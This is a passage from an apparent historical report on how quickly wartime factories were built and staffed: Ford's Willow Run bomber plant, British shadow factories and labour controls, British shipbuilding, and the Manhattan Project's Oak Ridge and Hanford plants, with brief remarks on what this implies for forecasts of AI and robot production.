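Consolidated's drawings were the first serious obstacle. They covered only about 80 per cent of the aircraft and were often inconsistent with each other. Some did not match the loft boards, the full-size outlines that defined the plane's curved surfaces. At Consolidated's San Diego plant this hardly mattered, because skilled workers corrected the differences on the shop floor. Ford, however, was hiring people who had never worked on an aircraft, and it was making tools that would repeat any error thousands of times.

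Ford's engineers had to redraw the whole plane. By one count, they turned about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000, with enough detail for beginners to follow. Johnstone, relying on a 1964 official history, says Ford redid 30,000 drawings. The counts may cover different stages of the work, but either way Ford needed much more detailed drawings than the plane's designer had ever used. The yards that adapted the British cargo ship into the Liberty ship had a similar problem, but the Liberty's hull and engine then stayed the same.

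The bomber's design kept changing in response to combat. This happened throughout the aircraft industry, but the changes were more disruptive at Willow Run because Ford had invested so heavily in tools for one exact design. The company made 21,000 jigs and fixtures, the frames and clamps that hold parts in position, but eventually used only 11,000. It scrapped the rest because the original drawings were wrong or the design had changed.

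Ford also shaped aluminium with hard steel dies. Aircraft makers preferred soft metal dies because they thought these would be gentler on the parts. The steel dies proved safe to use, and they were more precise and lasted longer. They were a good investment for making thousands of identical parts, but a die became useless once the part's design changed. Ford's methods would have been a poor choice for a company planning to build only fifty bombers, which is close to the 56 that Ford built in 1942.

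The delays also made the first bombers less useful. Ford built 490 of its first version, the B-24E, but most were out of date when they left the plant, and the army used them mainly for training. The early output figures therefore overstate what Willow Run contributed to the fighting.

### A factory without a town

The site had plenty of room for runways but very few houses. The museum puts it 35 miles from Detroit and Majerczyk 27, and no highway or streetcar line connected it to the city. Edsel Ford, the company's president, had expected the workforce to live in the Detroit area, but petrol and tyre rationing then made the long drive much harder. Buses ran 165 trips a day from the city. An expressway opened in September 1942, two days after the first bomber was finished.

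Many workers lived in tents and trailers near the plant, without proper water or sewers. In August 1942 the state police evicted a group of them because their camp was crowded and unsanitary. Majerczyk blames the poor housing for much of the absenteeism at Willow Run.

The car workers' union had proposed a planned town in 1941, and Roosevelt approved a preliminary survey that November. In May 1942 the federal housing agency announced a permanent community of 6,000 homes. Local conservatives opposed it because they feared that thousands of union members would change how the area voted. In August the War Production Board cut the project to 2,500 homes, and in October the agency switched to temporary buildings. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments in August. The apartments opened 21 months after Roosevelt approved the survey, longer than Ford had taken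 to get from a letter of intent to a bomber.

By then employment had peaked, at 42,506 in June 1943. The family housing also took no Black tenants until July 1944, although the plant employed Black workers and badly needed to keep them.

Ford struggled to keep the workers it trained. In one month it hired 2,900 and lost 3,100. According to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), Edsel Ford told visiting senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces. The plant then employed between 30,000 and 37,000 people. Ford had to train each replacement, even for simple jobs.

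Majerczyk also points to the company's treatment of its workers. Ford resisted unions until 1941, and its security department spied on employees and beat union organisers. Majerczyk argues that Willow Run's workers had to overcome this culture of fear before they could produce bombers, and that a union contract with a grievance procedure and seniority rules helped. The contract probably improved conditions, but Ford signed it before the plant's worst year, so it cannot by itself explain the later recovery.

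### The Truman Committee

Harry Truman, who chaired a Senate committee on waste and delay in the defence programme, visited Willow Run in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Just before the second visit, when critics were already calling the factory "Will It Run", the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) reported his complaint that there was "virtually no production" there or at a new Curtiss-Wright plant.

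Truman was not impressed when Edsel Ford's team blamed the design changes. But after the visit, members of Truman's committee also blamed design changes, along with a shortage of workers, and said the plant had improved greatly over the past year. The committee's later report was harsher, concluding that Ford had made its production line too much like one for cars, despite warnings from experienced aircraft makers.

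That was a fair account of why Willow Run was late, but a poor guide to whether the method would work. Truman complained that Willow Run built too few planes, but his committee found worse behaviour elsewhere. Time's *Truman v. a Giant*, on the committee's aircraft report of July 1943, described falsified tests and forged inspection records at a Wright engine plant near Cincinnati.

Forecasts of Willow Run's output were often too optimistic. In February 1943 Edsel Ford expected 20 bombers a day before the end of the year, or about 520 a month on a six-day week, but the plant averaged about 165 a month in the last two months of 1943. Charles Wilson of the War Production Board promised 500 a month "by the time the next snow flies". The Office of War Information, the government's news agency, was more accurate. In February 1943 it thought that the plant might reach its peak within a year, which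 was only a month or two early if the peak came in the spring of 1944.

### Moving work out of Willow Run

The most important change was moving some of the work out of Willow Run, which Ford agreed to do on 5 April 1943. Other Ford plants and outside suppliers took over many parts and sections, and Willow Run concentrated on final assembly. This put the work where there were already workers, housing and transport, and left fewer jobs to fill at Willow Run, the most remote site.

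The benefits took months to appear. On 11 August the army confronted Ford for repeatedly missing production schedules, and in September the army's procurement command suggested that the government take over the plant. These complaints fit the low average output between May and early November better than they fit the museum's account of steady growth. By that autumn Sorensen had also handed leadership of Willow Run to Mead Bricker, so the change in management may explain some of the improvement.

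Ford and the army also introduced design changes in larger batches, which let the plant build longer runs of the same aircraft. After building 490 B-24Es, the plant made 1,780 B-24Hs before switching to the next version in April 1944. A modification centre in Birmingham, Alabama, made many of the remaining changes.

Better housing and transport probably reduced absence and turnover, but most of the family apartments opened too late to have started the recovery. The evidence on pay is weaker. The standard week was 54 hours, with time and a half after 40, so an hourly worker earned 61 hours' pay. Women received the same rate as men for the same work. Henry Ford at first refused to hire women for the plant, but they eventually made up about 35 per cent of its employees. Good pay and a wider choice of recruits would have helped with the labour shortage, but they would not have fixed errors in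 the drawings.

By June 1944 employment at Willow Run was down to 28,411, a third below its peak a year earlier, while output was several times higher. These figures overstate the gain in productivity because much of the work had moved to other factories, whose employees are not counted. Labour hours per aircraft are a better measure if they include the work done elsewhere.

### Labour hours at Ford and Consolidated

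Johnstone compares the B-24 plants by hours of labour per pound of aircraft. He asks how much of Consolidated's experience each new plant could use, and calls the part it had to relearn the "learning loss". In his invented example, the original plant takes 20,000 hours for its first unit and just under 4,000 for its 150th. A second plant with no learning loss would also start at just under 4,000. With a loss of 20 per cent it would start at about 7,200, and with a loss of 100 per cent at 20,000.

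Consolidated's new plant at Fort Worth lost only 3 per cent of the labour savings that the San Diego plant had gained through experience, largely because managers and engineers moved there from San Diego. Douglas lost 47 per cent at Tulsa, and North American Aviation, which joined the production pool later, lost 54 per cent at Dallas. Ford lost 106 per cent, meaning that its first bombers took more labour per pound than Consolidated's first ones had.

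Some of this was Ford's choice, because it had rejected Consolidated's methods. Poor coordination made it worse. The companies that shared production of the B-17 had a joint committee for drawings, materials and improvements, and the two that joined Boeing lost only 12 and 2 per cent. The B-24 companies had no such committee. Ford in turn was slow to tell North American about design changes, and North American eventually had to redraw all the drawings Ford had sent.

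Ford later used less labour per pound of aircraft than San Diego, which none of the other new B-24 plants managed. One of its best ideas was a permanent jig for the wing's centre section. Ford used cranes to move wings in and out of this jig, while Consolidated set up a temporary one for each wing. The museum says this cut the labour from 250 hours to one.

Labour per aircraft at San Diego also fell, from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later, a drop of 42 per cent. Consolidated had adopted a moving assembly line and broken skilled jobs into simpler ones, so Ford was no longer competing with the outdoor workshop that had shocked Sorensen. Ford also built far more B-24s than the other new plants, which gave it more time to recover from its bad start. If the war in Europe had ended in late 1943, Willow Run would probably have looked like one of the programme's worst investments.

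### What Ford converted

Ford built Willow Run on farmland and filled it with new tools, though people often describe it as a car factory that switched to bombers. Ford's car machinery was of limited use for any kind of aircraft work. When the company prepared to make Pratt & Whitney engines at its main works, it had only about a tenth of the tools it needed.

Ford mostly converted its organisation. It moved production managers, engineers and recruiters to the new job, and later gave more of the work to its existing factories and suppliers. This was an advantage because the aircraft industry was so short of managers. But Ford's managers brought assumptions from making cars, including the belief that the design would not change once they had made the tools. Forecasts that use Willow Run as a precedent for converting car factories to make robots should therefore allow for new buildings, new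 tools and managers who have to learn a different product.

Ford chose not to buy Willow Run after the war, and a new company, Kaiser-Frazer, built about 739,000 cars there between 1947 and 1953.

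## British aircraft factories and the direction of labour

Britain turned to its car makers for help with aircraft in 1936, nearly five years before Ford broke ground at Willow Run. It did so because the government had budgeted money that the aircraft industry could not spend. The Air Ministry, which bought planes for the Royal Air Force, had expected to pay for much of its new expansion programme after March 1939. But the programme had to be complete by then, so officials moved £12 million of the spending into the two years before that date. Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* quotes a description of this as "a species of crazy finance".

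British companies built 893 military aircraft in 1935. The Air Ministry had hoped for about 3,000 in 1937, which was already optimistic, and the new budget implied 4,000. Sir Christopher Bullock, the ministry's senior civil servant, thought the existing aircraft companies had almost no chance of producing so many and proposed using car companies as well.

### The first shadow factories

In May 1936 the government approved a scheme in which it paid for new factories, and car companies equipped and managed them. Officials called these "shadow factories", and later used the same name for state-owned plants that aircraft companies ran.

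The first group of factories was to make engines designed by the Bristol Aeroplane Company. Seven car companies agreed to take part, but two soon dropped out. The ministry wanted each company to make about half of an engine so that it would learn enough to build whole engines in wartime. The companies preferred to make one group of parts each and leave assembly to Austin and Bristol. Their plan needed fewer tools and less of Bristol's time, and the ministry accepted it because of the deadline.

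One late factory could hold up all the others in the group. By February 1937 the car maker Humber had received 210 of the 3,000 drawings it needed for its tools. It then had trouble making the blower, which forces air into the engine, and by December its delays threatened the whole group's output. The ministry was also slow to order more engines. In early 1938 its head of production was privately advising factory managers to slow down so that they would not run out of work.

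According to Hornby's *Factories and Plant* (1958), the official history of Britain's war factories, the group delivered its first engine in November 1937, 18 months after approval. All the firms reached their monthly target in October 1938, 29 months after approval. According to Ritchie, the group produced 42 engines in June 1938, about 340 in June 1939 and 747 in June 1940. It was originally meant to deliver 4,000 engines by April 1939 but had delivered about 3,150 by that June. The first 500 engines cost £1,915 each and the next 500 cost £1,306 each, less than Bristol was charging for its own.

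The car companies contributed managers and engineers, but few machines. Until 1938 planners assumed they could convert a car engine factory to make aircraft engines by replacing some of its equipment. An investigation that year found that very little of the equipment would be suitable. Ford found the same in Detroit when it prepared to build aircraft engines.

The first shadow aircraft factories could only build existing designs, because companies new to aircraft needed complete drawings. Austin tooled up for the Battle, a light bomber that was obsolete by the time production began in 1938. It built 1,000, and Ritchie considers the spending on tools far too high for that number. From 1938 the ministry took the opposite risk and planned factories for bombers that had not yet flown.

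The table gives lead times for these and later factories, mostly from Hornby.

| Factory | Months from approval to first output | Months from approval to planned output |
|---|---|---|
| First shadow engine group | 18 | 29 |
| Large engine factories in general | up to 24 | just under 36 |
| Ford's engine factory in Manchester | 21 | 38 at most |
| Aircraft factories run by firms new to aircraft | at least 20 | – |
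| Two Wellington bomber factories run by the bomber's designer | 10 | – |

For the large engine factories, including Ford's, time is counted from when officials agreed on a site. New American engine plants took an average of 23 months to reach full operation, so Britain does not seem to have built faster, though it had started earlier. The Wellington factories were quick because experienced managers ran them and outside suppliers delivered large sections ready to assemble.

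Companies from outside the aircraft industry built over 97,000 of Britain's 250,000 wartime aircraft engines, but only 12 per cent of its aircraft. The most productive engine factory was Ford's in Manchester, which averaged 900 a month in the summer of 1944. It made the Rolls-Royce Merlin, after engineers had redrawn the whole engine for mass production. Unlike Willow Run in its early years, it could make almost the same product throughout, because Rolls-Royce's own factories handled most of the design changes.

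### Castle Bromwich

The largest of the shadow aircraft factories was at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. The government approved it in 1938 to build 240 Spitfire fighters a month, and chose Lord Nuffield, the owner of Morris Motors, to run it. The estimated cost had doubled to more than £4 million by early 1939. Nuffield's company promised 60 Spitfires a week from April 1940 but had delivered none by the middle of May.

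Winston Churchill had just become prime minister and had put Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner, in charge of a new Ministry of Aircraft Production. On 20 May Beaverbrook told the arms company Vickers-Armstrong to take over the factory. Vickers-Armstrong's subsidiary Supermarine had designed the Spitfire and was building it at Southampton.

The new managers found that the factory still lacked many of its tools and had neither the machines nor the people for the precision work that some parts needed. The machine department's system for tracking parts had collapsed, and there were too few jigs for assembling wings. Vickers ordered 24 more jigs, lent experienced staff from its other plants and replaced a production control system that workers had been able to abuse. It brought in Joseph Lucas, a maker of electrical equipment for cars, to reorganise the machine department, which was running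 efficiently by July.

Castle Bromwich delivered 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September. Better management probably explains the growth after June. But the new managers had been there less than six weeks when the first ten appeared, so much of the necessary work must have been done before they came. Ritchie allows that the factory may already have overcome many of its early problems. It had taken about two years from approval to first delivery, compared with at least 20 months for other firms new to aircraft. That made it at most a few months later than similar factories, though much later than Nuffield had promised.

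After German bombers hit Supermarine's Southampton works on 26 September, average deliveries there fell from 121 Spitfires a month in the third quarter to 59 in the fourth. Castle Bromwich averaged 76 a month that quarter, so it was already delivering more Spitfires than Southampton. It later reached a peak of 320 a month and built about 12,000 Spitfires, more than half of the total. By 1944 it needed half as many workers per Spitfire as Supermarine did, partly because it rarely made more than one version at a time.

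### The five favoured aircraft

Beaverbrook's ministry began by concentrating on a few aircraft that factories were already making. On 15 May 1940 officials chose the Wellington, Whitley and Blenheim bombers and the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters. Until at least the end of September, these five types had first claim on materials, parts and workers, including those already assigned to other aircraft. Air Marshal Sir Wilfrid Freeman, who ran aircraft development and production at the Air Ministry, had proposed much the same on 12 May.

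Deliveries of new fighters rose from 256 in April to 467 in September, according to *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of Michael Postan's official history of British war production. That was more than enough to replace the fighters lost in the Battle of Britain. The table shows deliveries of all aircraft, using official figures that Ritchie reproduces.

| Quarter | Aircraft delivered | Average per month | Structure weight, million pounds |
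|---|---|---|---|
| 1940, first | 2,381 | 794 | 8.9 |
| 1940, second | 3,951 | 1,317 | 15.7 |
| 1940, third | 4,607 | 1,536 | 18.2 |
| 1940, fourth | 4,110 | 1,370 | 16.0 |
| 1941, first | 4,515 | 1,505 | 18.7 |
| 1941, second | 4,865 | 1,622 | 20.9 |

Output was growing fast before Beaverbrook arrived. Companies delivered 719 aircraft in February 1940 and 1,081 in April. Plants approved in 1938 and 1939 were coming into use, including those that supplied the aircraft factories with metal. Between November 1939 and October 1940, monthly production of light alloy sheet, castings and other parts rose by about two thirds, with capacity that nobody could have built between May and September.

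The ministry also increased immediate output by giving up some later production. On average, six months passed between making the materials for an aircraft and delivering it, and factories normally kept a large stock of half-finished work. In the summer of 1940 they used up much of that stock, worked very long hours and made fewer spare parts. They also took 468 machine tools from new factories that were preparing to build a more advanced engine.

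In December 1939 the ministry told companies to devote 15 to 20 per cent of their output to spares. During the Battle of Britain, spares fell to less than 6 per cent of the output of complete aircraft. If companies had been following the earlier instruction, cutting spares would have let them deliver between 11 and 18 per cent more complete aircraft with the same resources. That is much less than the 93 per cent rise in total deliveries since the first quarter.

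Earlier investment therefore explains most of the increase in total output. The emergency measures had more influence on which aircraft the factories made. Fighter deliveries rose by 82 per cent between April and September, while average deliveries of all aircraft in the third quarter were only 42 per cent above the April figure.

Some of the output gained earlier was offset by lower output later. The ministry's production index, which allows for the size and complexity of aircraft, fell from 731 in August 1940 to 527 in January 1941. Bombing, shorter hours and the move to new types caused part of this fall, and before the war the Air Ministry had predicted a dip in the number of aircraft. By weight, deliveries in the first quarter of 1941 were already above the 1940 peak. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor* also treats the disruption as temporary and does not blame it for the failures of later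 years.

Beaverbrook's most lasting success was in repairs. The Air Ministry had created the repair organisation, but it was working far below capacity. The number of aircraft repaired each month rose from 177 in the second quarter of 1940 to 1,336 in the third quarter of 1941. In August and September 1940, repaired aircraft made up nearly 40 per cent of the Spitfires and Hurricanes reaching the RAF.

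His plans for new production were much less successful. In October 1940 the ministry aimed for 2,782 aircraft a month by December 1941, but output averaged 1,779 a month in the last quarter of that year. Ernest Hives, who ran Rolls-Royce's factories, told the ministry that its programmes meant nothing and said, "We take no notice of them." The October plan assumed that every stage of production could run several shifts a day, which required far more workers than the factories had.

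### Legal control of workers

Planners had relied on extra shifts since before the war. In 1938 they wanted enough capacity for 24,000 aircraft a year and expected a second shift to double what the factories could make. Hornby calls the use of extra shifts the least successful of the policies for expanding aircraft production. Even where an assembly plant could have run at night, its suppliers had to produce more parts first.

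The peacetime government had little power to find the workers. In the spring of 1938 it asked the engineering employers about moving people to factories making weapons. The employers strongly opposed this, and ministers put the question aside until employers and unions had discussed labour dilution.

In response to France's collapse, Parliament passed a new Emergency Powers Act in a single day, 22 May 1940. It let the government require people to put themselves, their services and their property at its disposal. Ernest Bevin, a trade union leader who had just become Minister of Labour, gained the authority to send almost anyone to almost any job. The United States never passed a comparable law.

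Bevin used this authority sparingly at first because he preferred people to move voluntarily. In June he restricted employers instead. Engineering firms could hire only through a government labour exchange or an approved union, which made it harder for them to take each other's workers. In July he banned strikes and lockouts unless he had been told of the dispute and had failed to refer it for settlement within three weeks.

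The Essential Work Order of March 1941 dealt with turnover, which took up so much effort in American aircraft factories. Once the ministry listed a factory as essential, its workers could not leave without permission from a government official. The employer also needed permission to dismiss anyone, except for serious misconduct. In return, workers got a guaranteed minimum weekly wage, and the ministry could insist on decent working conditions before it listed a factory.

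Women began to register for war work in April 1941, one age group at a time. That December Parliament made unmarried women between 20 and 30 liable to conscription. They could choose between the women's branches of the armed forces, civil defence and a job in industry. Officials could direct other women into work, but they did not compel mothers of young children and rarely sent married women away from home.

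For most of 1942 ministers still had no reliable way to compare competing claims on manpower. They had planned to take fit men from the building industry for the forces, for example, but then needed builders to put up camps and airfields for American troops. In December they approved the first full manpower budget. Officials had estimated how many more people could enter the forces and war industry by the end of 1943, and the services and production ministries had asked for about a million more than that. Ministers cut most of the requests heavily but treated aircraft production relatively generously.

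The manpower budget allocated workers among ministries, much as the Controlled Materials Plan allocated metal in America, and each ministry then decided which of its own programmes would go without workers.

### Aircraft programmes without enough workers

Some of the cuts came before the first budget. In September 1941 Churchill asked for 14,500 medium and heavy bombers by July 1943, 3,500 more than the existing forecast. According to *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, the ministry replied that current programmes had already absorbed a vast amount of labour and tools. Factories could not work round the clock, and housing, transport and some alloys were also short. The ministry promised 1,074 extra bombers by the deadline, then reduced that figure in December. It also dropped proposals for four new factories because it lacked the resources, including labour. Ritchie doubts that it could have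 found enough workers or managers for the new plants.

The effect of the labour shortage is clearer at two engine factories. In January 1942 the government approved £3 million of machine tools for an underground factory to build a new Bristol engine. The factory had so few skilled workers that its output never exceeded 42 engines a month. Another Bristol factory, at Accrington in Lancashire, grew quickly in its first year but then took at least another year to reach its planned output, a delay Hornby blames mainly on the labour shortage.

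Protecting factories from bombing made the labour shortage worse. After the attacks of 1940, Beaverbrook ordered companies to spread production over many small sites, and by December 1941 these held 23 per cent of the airframe industry's productive floor space. The scattered plants were almost immune to air attack, but they needed more storekeepers, drivers and supervisors. At Vickers's Weybridge works, the total workforce grew by 67 per cent between 1940 and 1943, while the number of people directly making aircraft grew by 35 per cent.

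The aircraft industry's workforce, including suppliers, still rose from 1.2 million in June 1941 to 1.7 million in December 1943. Ritchie compares these figures with output six months later, to allow for the time an aircraft took to build, and finds that output per person rose by 64 per cent. As skilled workers ran out and ministers cut labour allocations, the government spent more on machinery. The industry reached the planned rate of 2,500 aircraft a month in March 1944, almost two years later than planners had expected in 1939.

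### Strikes and effort

The legal power to keep people in a factory could not make them work harder. When the aircraft designer Sir Richard Fairey inspected Castle Bromwich in 1940, he reported that men arrived late, left early and took evenings off when they liked. That August the factory's managers estimated that the night shift was 50 to 60 per cent as efficient as the day shift, because workers were afraid of air raids.

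Strikes also continued, although they had been illegal in most circumstances since July 1940. Britain lost about 940,000 working days to them in 1940 and 3.7 million in 1944, when coal miners accounted for much of the total. In January 1942 a court sent three union officials to prison and fined about 1,000 miners over a strike at the Betteshanger colliery in Kent. The miners stayed out, and they were hard to punish because the country needed the coal. The government released the officials after eleven days, and most of the men never paid their fines.

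The arrival of new workers also caused disputes. In the autumn of 1943, thousands of workers, many of them women, went on strike at the Rolls-Royce engine factory near Glasgow because women were paid less for similar work. Yet Britain lost less than a quarter of a day per civilian worker to strikes in 1944. Strikes could seriously disrupt a particular mine or factory, but they limited national output much less than the number of available workers did.

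### Merchant shipbuilding

British merchant shipbuilding never boomed as American shipbuilding did. British yards launched just over 1 million gross tons in 1938 and completed 1.3 million in their best wartime year, equal to about 180 Liberty ships. (A gross ton measures a ship's enclosed space, not its weight.) The first three columns of figures below are from Hornby.

| Year | Merchant ships completed, thousand gross tons | Workers on new merchant ships, thousand | Workers on repair and conversion, thousand | Tons completed per worker on new ships |
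|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 801 | 28.8 | 44.0 | 28 |
| 1941 | 1,156 | 36.0 | 54.5 | 32 |
| 1942 | 1,301 | 38.2 | 57.5 | 34 |
| 1943 | 1,204 | 42.0 | 62.8 | 29 |
| 1944 | 1,014 | 41.3 | 65.2 | 25 |

British yards had launched more than 2 million tons in 1920, so their sites could support a higher output. Between the wars, however, the industry closed many yards and lost much of its workforce, and it did not get all of that capacity back. Another common explanation is that the yards were old and cramped. Most could not enlarge their slipways much, and several could not easily move the large prefabricated sections that made American yards so fast.

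Another explanation is craft demarcation, the rules that reserved each task for a particular trade, which made it harder to move people between jobs and to introduce new methods such as welding. Yet British yards used less direct labour on a ship like the Liberty than even the Richmond yard eventually did. Demarcation may have slowed recruitment or kept the yards from doing even better, but it did not make British ships require unusually large amounts of labour. The fall in output per worker after 1942 is harder to interpret, because new recruits, demarcation and interruptions from naval work could all have contributed.

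Repairs took far more labour than either explanation allows for. Throughout these years, about 60 per cent of the shipyard workers assigned to merchant ships were repairing or converting existing ones. At the 1942 rate of output per worker, they could have built almost 2 million more tons of new ships if there had been enough slipways and steel. Moving them to new construction would usually have been a mistake, because a repaired ship could return to sea much sooner than a new one could be finished. There was also a large backlog of repairs. In March 1941 more than 2.5 million tons of damaged shipping was waiting, twice what the yards could build in a year.

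Naval work took less capacity from merchant shipbuilding than might be expected. In 1942 the government moved 25 merchant slipways to escort ships, but Hornby estimates that naval work reduced merchant output by less than 10 per cent until 1944. The government had also stopped aiming for a boom in merchant shipbuilding. After the summer of 1940 its target never exceeded 1.25 million tons a year, and it lowered this to 1.1 million more than once. It could set such modest targets partly because American yards were building so many ships.

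Britain did expand one kind of shipbuilding quickly, by keeping most of the work out of the ordinary shipyards. In late 1940 the navy realised it would need large numbers of landing craft for tanks. It asked bridge builders and other engineering firms inland to make the sections, and reopened derelict yards on the coast to put them together. About 70 firms made parts. The monthly target rose from 10 craft in 1941 to 40 in 1942, and these firms and yards eventually built more than 1,100 of the 1,200 or so that Britain produced. In November 1943 the Cabinet wanted 75 more for the invasion of France and had to use the ordinary shipyards, which delayed seven merchant ships by about three months.

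## The Manhattan Project's factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford

Britain was too short of workers to build every bomber factory it wanted, and it could not build the factories for an atomic bomb either, although its scientists had done important early work on the theory. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project* that Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival, and reluctantly accepted American leadership.

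The Manhattan Project, which people now invoke when they call for a crash programme in AI, spent most of its money on factories. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, or plutonium, which had to be made from uranium in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not tell which of four production methods would work soonest, so they recommended pursuing all four. They dropped the centrifuge that November after its parts kept breaking, and the army added another method, thermal diffusion, in 1944.

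Three of the plants, code-named Y-12, K-25 and S-50, separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plutonium plants were at Hanford, Washington. The table gives the main dates for all these plants and their costs through the end of 1945, according to government accounts. "Useful output" means material that another plant or the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos could use.

| Plant | Approved | Ground broken | First operation | First useful output | Cost, $ million |
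|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 (electromagnetic separation) | December 1942 | February 1943 | Autumn 1943 | February 1944 | 478 |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | December 1942 | June 1943 | January 1945 | Spring 1945 | 512 |
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | June 1944 | July 1944 | September 1944 | October 1944 | 16 |
| Hanford reactors | December 1942 | August 1943 | September 1944 | Late 1944 | 390, with separation plants |
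| Hanford separation plants | December 1942 | 1943 | December 1944 | February 1945 | (included above) |

These plants account for about three quarters of the $1.9 billion in the accounts. Gosling's total of $2.2 billion probably includes some later spending.

Y-12 took 14 months to produce its first useful output, the same as the B-17 at Boeing's existing Seattle plant, but the comparison makes Y-12 look faster than it was because its first output was so small. By the end of February 1944 it had made about 200 grams of uranium containing 12 per cent uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium at an average of about 80 per cent, or roughly 2,000 times as much uranium-235. Y-12 finished making the bomb's uranium in July 1945, 31 months after approval. Plutonium took 26 months to reach Los Alamos.

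### Land

Colonel James Marshall, the project's first army commander, studied the Tennessee site during the summer of 1942 but did not buy it. Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, replaced him as head of the project on 17 September. Groves moved to acquire the land within two days.

The army normally bought land by negotiation, but for Oak Ridge it used condemnation, a court procedure that lets the government take property at once and settle the price later. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that ran the project, the government filed for 56,200 acres on 6 October and the court gave it possession from the next day. Officials asked the first owners to leave by 15 November, 40 days after the filing. About 3,000 people eventually had to leave.

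Many residents learned from notices fixed to their doors that the government was taking their land. Reba Holmberg showed the Atomic Heritage Foundation a notice addressed to her grandfather, James Jett. In it, a court clerk ordered an official to tell Jett that the government had taken possession of his 106 acres on 15 February 1943 for the Kingston Demolition Range, a cover name for the Oak Ridge site.

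Finding another farm was hard. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal dam-building agency, had recently flooded or bought much of the best land, and some of the families had already moved once for its projects. Prices rose as hundreds of owners searched at once. Petrol and tyres were rationed, and construction workers were moving into the empty houses.

Owners of 506 of the 806 properties settled for the government's appraisal or less. Another 151 negotiated a higher price, and 149 went to a jury. Appraisers valued one 145-acre farm at about $8,500, a panel appointed to inspect it put the loss at $12,250, and a jury awarded $16,000. On average, juries awarded 41 per cent more than the first appraisals. The owners who held out may have had the strongest cases, so this doesn't show that every appraisal was equally low. An investigator from the Department of Agriculture had judged the appraisals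 liberal enough. Complaints continued, and a congressional committee held hearings in August 1943.

The land finally cost about $2.6 million, 21 per cent above the first appraisals. The difference of $450,000 mattered a great deal to the farmers, but the army could easily have afforded better first offers, since the project at its peak spent that much about every four hours.

Hanford was much larger, at about 428,000 acres, but had only about 1,500 residents. According to the Manhattan District's history of the site, the army did not need to own all of it and planned to buy 127,000 acres, lease 189,000 and restrict the use of another 41,000. The government already owned the rest.

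A federal court gave the army possession of the Hanford land on 23 February 1943, when the orchards were dormant and appraisers could ignore the value of the crops. But the army let many farmers stay, and by summer they had valuable fruit on the trees. On 5 July it removed all the remaining owners and brought in a government company that used prison labour to harvest the crops. Secrecy made local people angrier, because they had heard that the land was for DuPont, the chemical company building the plant, and officials could not tell them its real purpose.

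The government was slow to pay Hanford's landowners. The War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, a memorandum of March 1944, puts the number of properties at about 2,000. The government had bought 683 directly and started condemnation on about 1,200. The owners of 226 of those 1,200, fewer than one in five, had received a partial payment. That October an assistant attorney general asked the court to hold no more trials until the Justice Department had made new appraisals. At the end of 1946, when Hanford had been supplying plutonium for almost two years, 237 cases were still open. Disputes over price could outlast the war without delaying construction, because the army already had the land.

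### The AAA rating

In July 1942 the project received a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. This ordinary rating helped hide the project's importance, but was too low to get the scarcest equipment. In early 1943, for example, project officials wanted $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, where 80 per cent of orders already had the higher AA-1 rating.

Groves therefore wanted the power to issue AAA ratings, the highest. According to Groves's memoirs, Donald Nelson of the War Production Board refused at first, but gave in when Groves said he would have to tell the president that the project should be abandoned because the board would not cooperate. A volume on priorities in the Manhattan District (1947) history dates the formal authority to 26 September 1942. The project could give an AAA rating to anything it could not otherwise get in time, a power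 the board delegated to nobody else.

By March 1946 the project had used AAA ratings for about $77 million of orders, only around 4 per cent of its cost. Yet from October 1944 to February 1945 it accounted for 41 per cent of the value of all AAA orders in the country, more than the rest of the army or the navy and all the civilian programmes together.

A supplier with too many top-rated orders could still be confused about which to fill first, even when they all came from one project. In the spring of 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago had more than 100 of the project's orders rated AAA, the top rating, and each contractor insisted that its own was the most important. For about a year army officers had to schedule almost everything the plant made. They placed representatives in the factories of other companies. One valve supplier had to reserve about 95 per cent of its capacity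 for machining alloy steel.

The project also looked for equipment and materials that already existed. Of the roughly 9,000 machine tools it acquired, some 4,000 were second-hand. When Los Alamos needed 70 tools in early 1944, manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. Officers learned that the navy was cancelling contracts at the Brewster aircraft factory on Long Island, stationed a man there to stop anyone else removing the tools, and got all 70. For one laboratory order, they collected 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying a few pieces at a time from warehouses around the country.

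The Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed metals, required estimates every quarter, but nobody could forecast the project's needs because engineers were still changing the designs. The project repeatedly asked for emergency allotments of some metals while returning unused allotments of others. A programme without its political support would probably have had to wait until the next quarter for more metal.

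### Treasury silver

Y-12's magnets needed so much copper that supplying it would have disrupted the production of artillery shells. Silver conducts electricity better than copper, and the US Treasury had a large unused stock of it. The project first estimated that it needed 6,000 tons of silver, but this rose to about 14,700 tons as the plant grew.

Contractors made the bullion into strips and wound them into magnet coils. They also used silver for the heavy bars that carried current around the top of the magnets. The army guarded the metal, and the Treasury got almost all of it back after the war. A private company could hardly have bought so much silver for a temporary job, but the government already owned it and could lend it to the project.

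Silver from government vaults replaced scarce copper at Y-12, but the government had no similar stock to substitute for electronic tubes, generators and regulators. Gosling considers the shortage of these parts the most serious threat to Groves's deadline for the plant.

### Power

Oak Ridge could draw on the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams and power stations, but a lack of spare power was one reason the army built the main plutonium plant elsewhere. The site was also too small for the plant and uncomfortably close to Knoxville in case of a reactor accident.

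K-25 got its own power station because its thousands of pumps had to keep running and its designers wanted electricity at several frequencies that the public network did not supply. Contractors began preparing the site in June 1943 and a year later had almost finished what became the largest steam-powered electricity station in the world.

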